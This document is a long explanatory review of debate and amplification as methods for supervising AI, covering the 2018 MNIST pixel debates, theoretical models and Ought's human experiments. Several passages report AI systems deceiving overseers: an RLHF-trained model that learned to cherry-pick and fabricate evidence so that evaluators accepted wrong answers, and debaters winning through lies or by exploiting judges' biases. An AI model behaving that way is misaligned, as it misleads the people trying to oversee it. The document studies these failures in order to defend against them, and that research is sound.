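# Debate and amplification as ways to supervise AI, from the MNIST and human experiments to language models

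## The supervision problem and the two proposals

Debate and amplification are methods for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, usually a person, and training rewards each for winning. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, has copies of an AI system answer them, and combines the results. The system then learns to reproduce the combined answer. Both methods belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

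In 2018 no AI system could argue competently in ordinary language, so researchers first tested the ideas on images of digits, on small algorithmic puzzles, and with people playing the part of the AI. Experiments with language models began in 2021.

### Why approval stops working as a training signal

A learning system needs some measure of success to train on. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that measure comes from. A program can compute the result of a game of Go, and a person can supply the right label for a photograph. But a person can't demonstrate how to set economic policy or manage the security of a large computer network, and could perhaps rate an attempt only after years of watching what happens, which is far too slow. Developers then tend to train on something easier to measure, such as users'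 reported satisfaction, which a system can raise by manipulating the users.

A version of this problem arises in language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. No step measures truth directly, so the ratings track truth only while raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. When they can't, the training produces models that merely sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

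Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small model to answer questions about long texts, then gave 35 hired evaluators the text and up to three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. RLHF barely improved the model's correctness. But among questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The model had learned to select evidence that favored its answer and sometimes to invent it.

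The evaluators in that study were limited by time rather than ability, since people who read such texts without a time limit answer over 90% of the questions correctly. Extra time might not help someone overseeing a system far more capable than they are. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability widens, and conclude that overseers of sufficiently powerful systems will need help from AI.

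### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed getting that help from a game in which a second system argues against the first.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two may give the same one.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won, on an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.

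In debate, one agent's win is the other's loss. The agents improve through self-play, training against copies of themselves. After training, developers can use the opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

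The debate does not end when the judge feels certain. After Bob's opening, the judge might have been sure of Bali, having forgotten about the passport, and a moment later just as sure of Alaska, not knowing about the expedited service. An agent also may not change its answer midway. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a sufficient objection to Alaska.

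The arguments about the holiday form an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path through it. That can be enough if both players are strong, because each will have chosen the best reply available, so the loser presumably had nothing better on the unexplored branches. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game to the end, without understanding the moves. Irving and colleagues also proved that, for an idealised judge with limited computing power, debate can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the class of problems whose answers such a judge could check directly.

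With real judges, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, a lying agent loses to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training favours honesty. They treated the claim as something to test and listed ways it might fail. A judge who already believes the falsehood may refuse to change their mind. The decisive step may involve concepts the judge lacks. Debate is also poorly suited to conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, because a single contested point decides the game.

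In the proposed game, an agent would choose what to defend, so nobody is forced to lie. Most experiments depart from this by assigning one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, which forces the second debater to lie. This gives a clear test of whether honesty is the best strategy, which it is if the honest side beats every liar.

### Amplification

Amplification, unlike debate, has no opponent. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly, splits it into smaller questions, passes these to copies of the current AI system and combines the replies into an answer. The system then trains to imitate the person and the copies working together. At first its replies are useless and the person does all the work, so the system learns only what the person could answer alone. The person can then use the system's simple answers to handle slightly harder questions, the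 system learns these too, and the loop repeats. If all goes well, the final system approximates a huge team of copies of the person, without running the team. This requires that hard thinking can be split into small pieces for workers who each see little of the whole, a hypothesis called factored cognition. Christiano and colleagues did not test it in 2018, when they used a hand-written algorithm to split the questions. The two proposals are closely related, and Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better.

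### Stand-ins for a superhuman debater

A proper test of debate needs debaters that reason better than the judge, and in 2018 such systems existed for board games and little else. Irving and colleagues suggested replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by showing the debaters something the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they may reveal. Their own experiment hid a handwritten digit from an image classifier, which saw only four or six of its pixels. Most later experiments hid a story from the judge. Such an information gap is easy to create, but it makes debate partly a matter of finding evidence, because a debater may win by quoting the decisive sentence without reasoning any better than the judge.

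The alternative is a capability gap, in which debaters and judge see the same material but the debaters are better at the task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) created one by having a strong language model debate mathematics, logic and science questions before weaker models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured the gap by letting each model attempt the problems alone. On one set of abstract grid puzzles, the debater solved 62.5% and its judge 12.5%. On programming problems, the debater in one pair of models solved 73.7% and the judge 65.2%. Both cases count as a strong debater before a weak judge, but the gap in the first is about six times as large.

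*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) recommended that people take the role of the AI debaters until language models could argue. The judge would be human anyway, and much of the uncertainty concerned human psychology, which researchers could study without machine learning. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct a judge's mistakes if the judge was skilled enough to follow arguments he or she could not have devised. If the judge fell below that threshold, debaters would learn to exploit the judge's biases and make matters worse. This was an intuition, and they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

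Irving and Askell also describe what a good test requires. The experimenters must know the true answer, the judge must not, and the false answer has to be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge but not have room to write out a complete proof. The judge also needs something to check, which rules out a debate over a coin flip the judge never sees. Finally, human liars must not give themselves away. In an informal game about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, the honest debater usually won, but Irving and Askell distrusted the result. A judge could spoil the game by giving each side fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to lie fluently at speed. A result that depends on this might not carry over to machines. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, a lay judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question,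 and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

They wanted such experiments to test whether the *winning* strategy is honest. Debate looks better than it is when the liars are clumsy and worse when the honest debaters are, so a failure with human participants does not by itself show that the method doesn't work.

### Measures and baselines

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer, right or wrong. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, computed it in two passes. Debaters A and B first argue over N questions, and the judge picks A's answer on k of them. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the two then swap sides and argue over the same questions again, and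 this time the judge picks A's answer on m of them. A's win rate is the average of the two passes:

$$\text{win rate of A} = \frac{k + m}{2N}$$

A value above one half means A is the more persuasive debater. Judge accuracy was measured in debates between two copies of the same model.

Measuring judge accuracy requires an answer key, but measuring a debater's win rate doesn't, so developers can use win rate as a reward on questions where nobody knows the answer. If training raises a debater's win rate while judge accuracy falls, the debater is probably winning by exploiting the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking.

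A judge's accuracy means little without a comparison, such as the direct-answer baseline, which is the judge's accuracy with no debater or adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked the same judges before and after the debate instead of using a separate baseline group. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, so any gain is measured from a deliberately misinformed starting point.

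Michael and colleagues introduced the other common comparison, consultancy. A single adviser argues for one answer, the judge asks questions, and no opponent replies. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a persuasive system is as likely to mislead as to inform. Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues conceded about their own results.

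Debate can easily beat consultancy without helping the judge, as an invented example shows. Suppose a judge working alone gets 70 of 100 questions right. In consultancy, the adviser defends the right answer on 50 of them and persuades the judge on 45. On the other 50, the adviser defends the wrong answer and the judge rejects it only 15 times, for a total of 60 right. If the judge gets 70 right after watching debates, debate scores ten points higher than consultancy but no higher than the judge alone.

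In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. If the same adviser has that choice, is right on 80 of the 100 questions, and is as persuasive as before, the judge scores 78, well above debate. But the judge also approves 14 of the adviser's 20 mistakes, and training on those verdicts would reinforce them. Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline because it does not handicap the adviser by making it defend answers it would reject.

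### QuALITY and the comparison across experiments

Many of the experiments with an information gap take their hidden texts from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 stories and articles, which average some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Three quarters of the texts are fiction from the free archive Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction. One question is why a character called Syme accepted a mission with a man called Tate. The correct answer is that he expected a reward, and the other options are that he needed a way back to Earth, respected Tate or had no plan for his life.

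Pang and colleagues identified the difficult questions by giving five people 40 seconds to search the text and another five seconds to answer, while others read it without a time limit. The HARD subset consists of the 3,360 questions that most of the timed group got wrong. Readers without a time limit still answered 89.1% of these correctly. Debate researchers usually use this subset, keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and withhold the text from the judge. The stories are fictional, so general knowledge helps the judge little. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer.

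QuALITY suits debate well, perhaps too well. *L-Eval*, a 2023 benchmark that reuses some of its questions, warns that most QuALITY questions can be answered by extracting paragraphs from the text, which is what a debater with a quotation tool does. Models have also become much better at the reading task. The best model that Pang and colleagues tried scored 55.4%, but by 2024 a language-model judge that could read the story scored 92.5% in tests by Khan and colleagues. The judge's task in these debates is hard because the experimenters hide the story.

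Scores from debates about nearly blank images of digits and from debates about science-fiction stories can therefore rise or fall together for unrelated reasons. An early experiment anticipated a later one if the same factor determines success in both. If the digit debates worked because the liar had to commit to an answer in advance, then dropping that rule should also make debates between language models work less well. If human debates failed because the honest side could not find the error in a long argument, debates between language models should fail at the same step. A model debate that fails because the judge ignores a sound objection has failed for a different reason, even if the accuracy is the same.

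## The 2018 MNIST pixel debates

The first debate experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, to create an information gap. Two players saw a whole digit, while the judge saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. Each pixel stood for one point in a conversation.

### How the game ran

Irving and colleagues first trained the judge, a small convolutional network of the kind usually used to recognise images. Its input showed which pixels were visible and how bright they were. For each training image, they picked six non-black pixels at random, so every visible pixel lay on the stroke of the digit. They trained a second judge on four pixels per image. Given random pixels, the six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

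The researchers then froze the judges, because training them during the debates would have required the correct labels, and debate is meant to work without those labels.

1. One player receives the correct digit to defend. The other picks a wrong one, and both state their digits.
2. The players take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, until six (or four) are visible.
3. The judge computes a score for each of the ten digits from those pixels. The player whose digit scores higher wins, and the other eight scores don't count.

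In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Irving and colleagues described a game in which the image shows a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which both digits have. Bob, who is honest, reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s are empty, and the judge chooses 5.

Both players chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, and neither was trained. Before each move, the search tried 10,000 continuations of the game, had the judge score the resulting pixels, and concentrated on continuations that scored well for that player. The player then revealed the pixel that the search had tried most often.

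Precommitment is the rule that a player must name a digit in advance and stick to it. To find the best lie under this rule, Irving and colleagues played nine games per image, one for each wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies won. The search is partly random, so the best of nine results also reflects luck. To reduce this effect, they averaged three runs of each game. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate was a little over one percentage point lower.

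"AI safety via debate" also reports a harder version without precommitment, in which the liar doesn't name a digit and wins if the judge's top choice among all ten digits is wrong.

### What precommitment changed

| Visible pixels | Judge on random pixels | Who moves first | Honest wins, no precommitment | Honest wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
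| 4 | | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | | average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | | average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With precommitment, the honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. These figures can fairly be compared with the judge's accuracy on random pixels, even though choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten. To win an image, the honest player had to beat all nine lies, which on any fixed set of pixels is the same as the true digit having the highest score of the ten.

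Irving and colleagues suggested that the gain arose because an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie, so a half-honest, half-malicious selection is still more helpful than a random one. They did not test a game in which a single player chooses all the pixels, the equivalent of consultancy, so the results can't separate the benefit of having an opponent from the benefit of having someone who sees the image choose the pixels.

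Without precommitment, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. In the worst case, with four pixels and the honest player moving first, it was 51.0%, less than three points better than random pixels. The liar could switch from one false digit to another in response to the replies, so the honest player had to guard against nine lies with two or three pixels. This is the same move as Alice's switch to Hawaii in the holiday debate, and the rules of debate forbid it. Irving and colleagues took the drop as a sign that short debates can work because a fixed claim leaves far fewer arguments to cover.

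Moving second was an advantage for either player. Irving and colleagues reasoned that if the first player had a winning strategy, the second could copy it by ignoring the first player's latest move each turn. The second player also places the last pixel, so the first cannot respond to it. With no precommitment, the honest player's win rate was 17.4 percentage points higher when it moved second in four-pixel games, and 14.1 points higher in six-pixel games. Precommitment cut both differences to about three points. Presumably an uncommitted liar gains most from the last move, because by then it is clear which wrong digit is closest to winning.

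Even with precommitment, the liar won six-pixel debates on 11.1% of images. The judge's mistakes on random pixels followed no obvious pattern, but successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues blamed the rule against revealing black pixels. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest player was not allowed to show one.

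### From pixels to people

The pixel game tested a narrow kind of dishonesty. Players could select pixels to mislead the judge, but they could not misreport a pixel, and they could not make or answer arguments. They could also use the actual judge without limit while planning their moves, including on the test images. Irving and colleagues described this as the limit of debaters that generalise perfectly. Because of this access, the experiment could not show whether debaters can learn to play this well or whether training would be stable.

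The players also did not choose whether to be honest. If an honest player beating every liar shows that an agent trained to win would be honest, then such an agent would lie on the images where a lie wins.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a debate game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything, true or false, and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the image to show where things are. Each may also reveal one real pixel per game. Irving and colleagues recommended assigning the sides at random, because two people who chose their own sides might both tell the truth out of habit.

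Limiting the debaters to revealing one pixel is less restrictive than it sounds. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden in effect admits that she is right. In one example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the image shows a dog, says the rectangle contains a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit his earlier ones, until the two disagree about a pixel that Alice can reveal.

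The honest player usually won, but Irving and colleagues published no count of wins. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to make the game fair to the liar. They expected some readers to accept the result for cats and dogs but still doubt that debate could correct a judge's mistaken moral view.

### When revealing features favours the truth

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a mathematical model. In their "feature debate", the world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, much like the brightness of a pixel. A question asks for the value of some function *f* of those features, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature. They choose answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ at the same time, then take turns revealing one feature each for *N* rounds. The judge starts with correct probabilities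 for every possible world, updates them on the 2*N* revealed features, and reaches a final estimate *f̂*. The first debater's score is

$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

and the second debater's score is the negative of this. A debater therefore gains by being closer than the opponent to the judge's estimate, whether or not that estimate is right. The judge treats the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance, as the MNIST classifier did, and makes no allowance for the debaters' reasons for choosing them.

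If the answer depends on *N* features or fewer, the debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of them regardless of what the other does. With *N* + 1 relevant features, the judge's error can reach its maximum. Suppose the question is whether *N* + 1 features all equal exactly 1, and they do. The judge thinks it almost impossible for an unseen feature to equal exactly 1, and so answers "no" until all of them are visible. The honest debater can reveal only *N* of them, so the liar wins by revealing irrelevant features.

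Debate also fails on some questions because the judge never settles on an answer. Suppose the features are switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number of them are on. A judge who has seen all but one switch still thinks the chance is 50%. If neither debater has enough turns to reveal every switch without the other's help, both do best by answering "one half", although they know the truth is 0 or 1. If most switches are instead normally off, the judge is confident after every turn but switches to the opposite answer whenever a debater reveals one that is on.

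A liar can also stall by revealing a feature that looks like a fatal problem, which forces the honest debater to use a turn to reveal another feature that resolves it. If there are enough such problems, or each takes several turns to resolve, the debate ends before the honest debater has made the main case.

Kovařík and Carey proposed a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the answer. Let *δ* be how much the judge's final estimate changes with the order of play when both debaters play perfectly. The worst-case error is then at least *δ*/2, so if the result changes a lot when the debaters swap places, the debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth. The pixel results fit this pattern, since without precommitment move order mattered much more and the honest player did worse. But a debate can pass this check and still fail, as in the example where all the features equal 1 and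 the judge reaches the same wrong answer whoever goes last.

The model gives better results when each feature is an independent piece of evidence, as the pros and cons of buying a car roughly are. The weights of the evidence then add up (in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds for one side), each debater reveals the strongest items on their own side, and the order of play doesn't matter. Any error comes from evidence the debaters had no time to reveal. Suppose the true answer has 100 weak items behind it, each worth 0.1, and the false answer has three strong ones, each worth 2. The full evidence favours the truth by 10 to 6, a probability of about 98%. After three rounds, the judge has seen 0.3 for the truth and 6 against it, and gives the truth a probability of about 0.3%. The liar wins without saying anything false. Irving and colleagues had worried about conclusions that, like the true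 answer here, rest on many weak pieces of evidence.

Kovařík and Carey also considered debates in which each turn reveals only one binary digit of a feature. If each successive feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, the error after *N* rounds is at most

$$\frac{L}{2^{\lfloor\sqrt{N}\rfloor}}$$

where *L* limits how much the answer can vary overall. After 16 rounds the bound is *L*/16. Such a debate can come close to the truth long before the judge has seen everything.

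The model does not cover biased judges or false statements about features. It also cannot represent a claim such as "that brown patch is the dog's ear", which commits a debater to many facts at once and which the opponent can then test. Kovařík and Carey thought that such claims, and rules that hold debaters to them, were probably critical to whether debate works. The cat-or-dog game relied on such claims, while debaters in the pixel game committed only to a choice of digit.

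### What the 2018 paper feared

Irving and colleagues listed several worries about the judge. One is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. An honest debater may also build on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not, and a debate that follows a single line of argument may never return to that premise. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and training people to judge. They also expected strong debaters to try to influence the judge's biases, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise.

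Another worry is that the judge can't follow the debate. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma. Because she said "first", she can't switch to a different mistake when challenged, and the debate narrows to one logical step that the judge might check without understanding the terms. They still worried that a debater might slip in a step with a hidden flaw and the opponent might fail to point it out. A judge might also lose track of a hundred statements even if each is easy to check alone.

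They had further worries about the debaters and their training:

- The theory describes perfect play, and real agents will only come near it. Such agents might mislead the judge, and a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent can't refute.
- Training might go in circles. Once both agents are honest, they may forget how to expose lies, and then lying pays again.
- The judge's opinion might still swing with every statement at the end of a debate. Experimenters can detect this by asking for the judge's view along the way.
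- An agent might turn to judge hacking, which later training experiments looked for. In the extreme case it might talk a person into doing something dangerous. Irving and colleagues hoped that short statements would give the opponent a chance to object first.
- Debating well might take more capability than answering well. Systems trained by debate would then be weaker than systems trained without it, and developers would have a reason not to use it.
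- In a question about a random process, such as a long simulation, a liar could choose the chance events so that every step looks ordinary and the outcome as a whole is wildly improbable. Irving and colleagues knew of no natural form of debate that prevents this.

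## Amplification on algorithms and with human teams

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on puzzles regular enough for a short program to replace the person who splits the questions. The method worked, but the experiment didn't test whether people can split hard questions into useful pieces. A small non-profit then spent more than a year trying to find out with human teams.

### The training loop

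Call the model in training X and the expert who splits the questions H. Involving H in every training example would cost too much, so Christiano and colleagues added a second model, H′, which learns to imitate the expert. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question and asks X a subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H combines the replies into an answer, and the program saves the whole exchange.
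2. H′ trains on the saved exchanges to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies.
3. H′ takes H's place and works with X on many more questions. The program saves each question with its answer.
4. X trains to give those answers directly, without asking subquestions.

H′ has less to learn than X because it only splits questions and combines answers. But it has to keep training, because X's answers change as X improves and H reacts to them. X never learns to split questions and may solve the problem in a completely different way from H. This is useful because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

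### A worked example

One of the five tasks concerns permutations, rules that shuffle a set of numbers. Take the numbers 1 to 8 and a rule that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 6 and 6 back to 1. Write *σ*(*x*) for the number that the rule sends *x* to, and *σ*ᵏ(*x*) for the result of applying the rule *k* times. In the experiment the sets grew to 64 numbers and *k* went up to 63. H splits every question by halving *k*:

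$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

To find *σ*⁵(1), H asks X for *σ*²(1), and a competent X replies 7. H then asks for *σ*²(7), and X replies 8. Finally, H looks up *σ*(8), which is 5. H can look up a single application of the rule at any time. These look-ups are always correct, and all the true information in the training comes from them.

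H can work out second and third powers from look-ups alone, so X learns those first. H can then use X's answers to work out powers 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and after two more doublings every power up to 63. To find *σ*¹¹(1), for instance, H gets *σ*⁵(1) = 5 and *σ*⁵(5) = 7 from a later version of X, then looks up *σ*(7) = 2.

Mistakes also pass from each level to the next. Each answer above the lowest level depends on two replies from X, so if X is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the answers it trains on at the next level are right only about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues observed a lag of this kind. H′ and X together were slightly less accurate at each level than X alone was at the level below, and X alone lagged behind the pair it was imitating, but it still learned the task.

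In the other tasks, X had to follow a chain of variable definitions, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, identify which tree in a forest contains a given point, and find the distance between two points in a network. The network task shows that H does not need to split a question cleanly into smaller ones. To choose the first step of a route, H compares X's suggestion with an alternative, which is either a second suggestion from X or a random neighbouring point. H asks X for the distances and keeps whichever point is closer to the destination. Each round improves the guess a little, and X learns from the improved guess.

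### How amplification compared with training on true answers

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which X trains on the correct answers. Both methods started with small puzzles and moved on to larger ones. Amplification solved all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than supervised learning. It also used about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to produce each answer before X could learn from it.

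Amplification needed less of the expert's time than supervised learning, which used tens of millions of correct answers, more than any human expert could supply. Amplification called on H between 6,000 times (for the variable definitions) and 24,000 times (for the distances). X still trained on many answers, but H′ and X generated them.

The hand-written splitting rules depended on somebody knowing a good way to divide each task. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments also didn't test whether a model could learn the messier way a person would divide a task. The researchers chose the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask was likely to appear among them. For a realistic task, the designers would have to build such a collection.

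Christiano and colleagues gave the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport as a realistic task. A person might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risk, then divide cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. They couldn't look up how much disruption a new line is worth. The researchers hoped X would learn such value judgements from the way people combine the answers, but the number puzzles don't involve any.

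### Reading tests and programming puzzles

Ought (2018), a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, wanted to learn whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into parts. Until the middle of that year, it had run only informal trials in which one user wrote all the subquestions. That user knew the whole problem, so the trials couldn't show what happens when workers see only their own part.

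In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions using Mosaic, its web application for splitting questions into trees. Each session had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, the problems were reading questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each participant saw one piece of a problem at a time and usually had 90 seconds to work on it.

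The teams solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Sessions lasted an hour, but a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up. Ought believed participants could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and preferred to limit how much text they could read and write instead.

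To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", participants with full background information who answered the less interesting subquestions directly. Oracles do roughly the job of the model X in the 2018 algorithm, where the human H breaks a question into subquestions once and X answers them from what it has already learned. Without a trained model or an oracle, a human team has to work through the entire tree of subquestions each time, which makes it far slower than the algorithm.

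In Relay, the other 2018 experiment, people worked one after another instead of in a tree. Ben Goldhaber ran it, using mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. One such puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then left notes and code for the next player, who had seen none of the earlier work. Players could read the whole puzzle if they had time, so Relay was a less strict test of factored cognition than Mosaic.

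By Ought's first count, 98 people had signed up for Relay and taken 281 turns on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work. They solved four of the puzzles, or 10%. But the average puzzle received only seven turns, or 70 minutes, and the organisers expected a player working alone to need between 20 and 90 minutes. Relay had no comparison group working alone, and some of the players could not have solved the puzzles in any format.

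Some failures seem to come from dividing the work. Players inherited strangers' mistakes and had little time to look for them. In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one puzzle, and an error in a single line of code survived to the end. Players also needed several turns to learn that tidying up for the next person could be more useful than continuing with the puzzle. Ought found that it helped when players restated the problem simply, wrote tests for individual pieces and kept a list of next steps.

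### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019 the researchers stopped asking teams to produce answers and began asking them to check them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains the change using the task of listing the nouns in a sentence. In "factored generation", a participant lists the nouns with help from others. In "factored evaluation", the participant decides which of two proposed answers is better.

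Part of the reason was practical. If experts or trained models can already give good answers, there is little point in rebuilding them from tiny pieces, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. This piecemeal approach had also required enormous trees. Ought could shrink them by having oracles answer whole branches and letting an adversary choose which branch to expand, but a game with an adversary is already close to factored evaluation.

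Ought was also interested in evaluation because it could help with training. A worked example shows a model what to do, but if the model can't copy it exactly, developers can't tell from the example alone which imperfect copy is better. They can compare the copies by evaluating them, and use the results as a reward.

The new experiments were much like debate. A judge had to decide what the author of a music review on the website Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read the review each gave an answer, one honest and the other plausible but wrong. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new game in which a different judge chose between the experts' two replies. These games formed a tree, and at the bottom a judge had to decide without asking further questions. The experts could mislead,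 but they could not falsify a quotation or its position in the text.

By October 2019, Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. In one tree, 22 people worked on 195 assignments and asked 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching an answer. The researchers responded with a version in which the two experts agreed on a single branch to explore and conceded the rest, much as a debate follows a single path through the possible arguments.

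Ought had hoped that participants would develop good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win, but they mostly found tricks that suited the rules of the game or the style of Pitchfork reviews. Even skilled judges sometimes misread a question, which could let the dishonest expert win. The researchers therefore decided to design the strategies themselves, give each piece to several people, and start again with very small trees.

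### Arguments about film reviews

The experiment that followed used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert, and Ought (2020) published it as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and argued for it in both cases. In the short version, quotations from the review supported the claim directly. In the longer version, quotations supported several subclaims, which in turn supported the claim. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

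Each judge saw one step of the argument, but not the review. Some read a few quotations and estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true. Others read the subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all of them were. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

The researchers combined several judges' estimates to decide whether a step passed. A step passes if a chosen summary of the estimates, such as the median or the more sceptical 25th percentile, is above a chosen threshold. If four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the median is 25% and the 25th percentile is 17.5%.

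The main analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones, and the experiment collected 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim with no argument guessed correctly in 20 of 51 cases, no better than chance. Ought then searched for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

| | Claim alone | Claim with quotations | Claim with subclaims and quotations |
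|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims that were true | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| True claims accepted | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| All claims classified correctly | 55% | 65% | 69% |

With the longer arguments, the procedure accepted 11 claims, only one of them false, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Its accuracy was 69%, a real but small improvement over the 51% it would have achieved by rejecting everything, and the researchers picked the settings after seeing the data. At the best setting, a step failed, in effect, whenever its most sceptical judge rated it below 23%. Accuracy fell to 59% with the 25th percentile of the judges' ratings and a threshold of 50%, and to 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%.

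The results varied this much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe the claims. On most steps, their average estimate of the probability that the claim was true was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false one. The judges agreed that some true claims were obviously true, but they never all found a false claim obviously false.

Ought examined nine false claims that had passed at one setting. One was that a film features high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Details throughout the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the critic could reply with only 200 characters of quotation and no explanation.

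Another argument was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was excited because of the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the gap between the subclaims and the conclusion, and the critic could not point it out because no sentence in the review describes a gap in an argument about the review.

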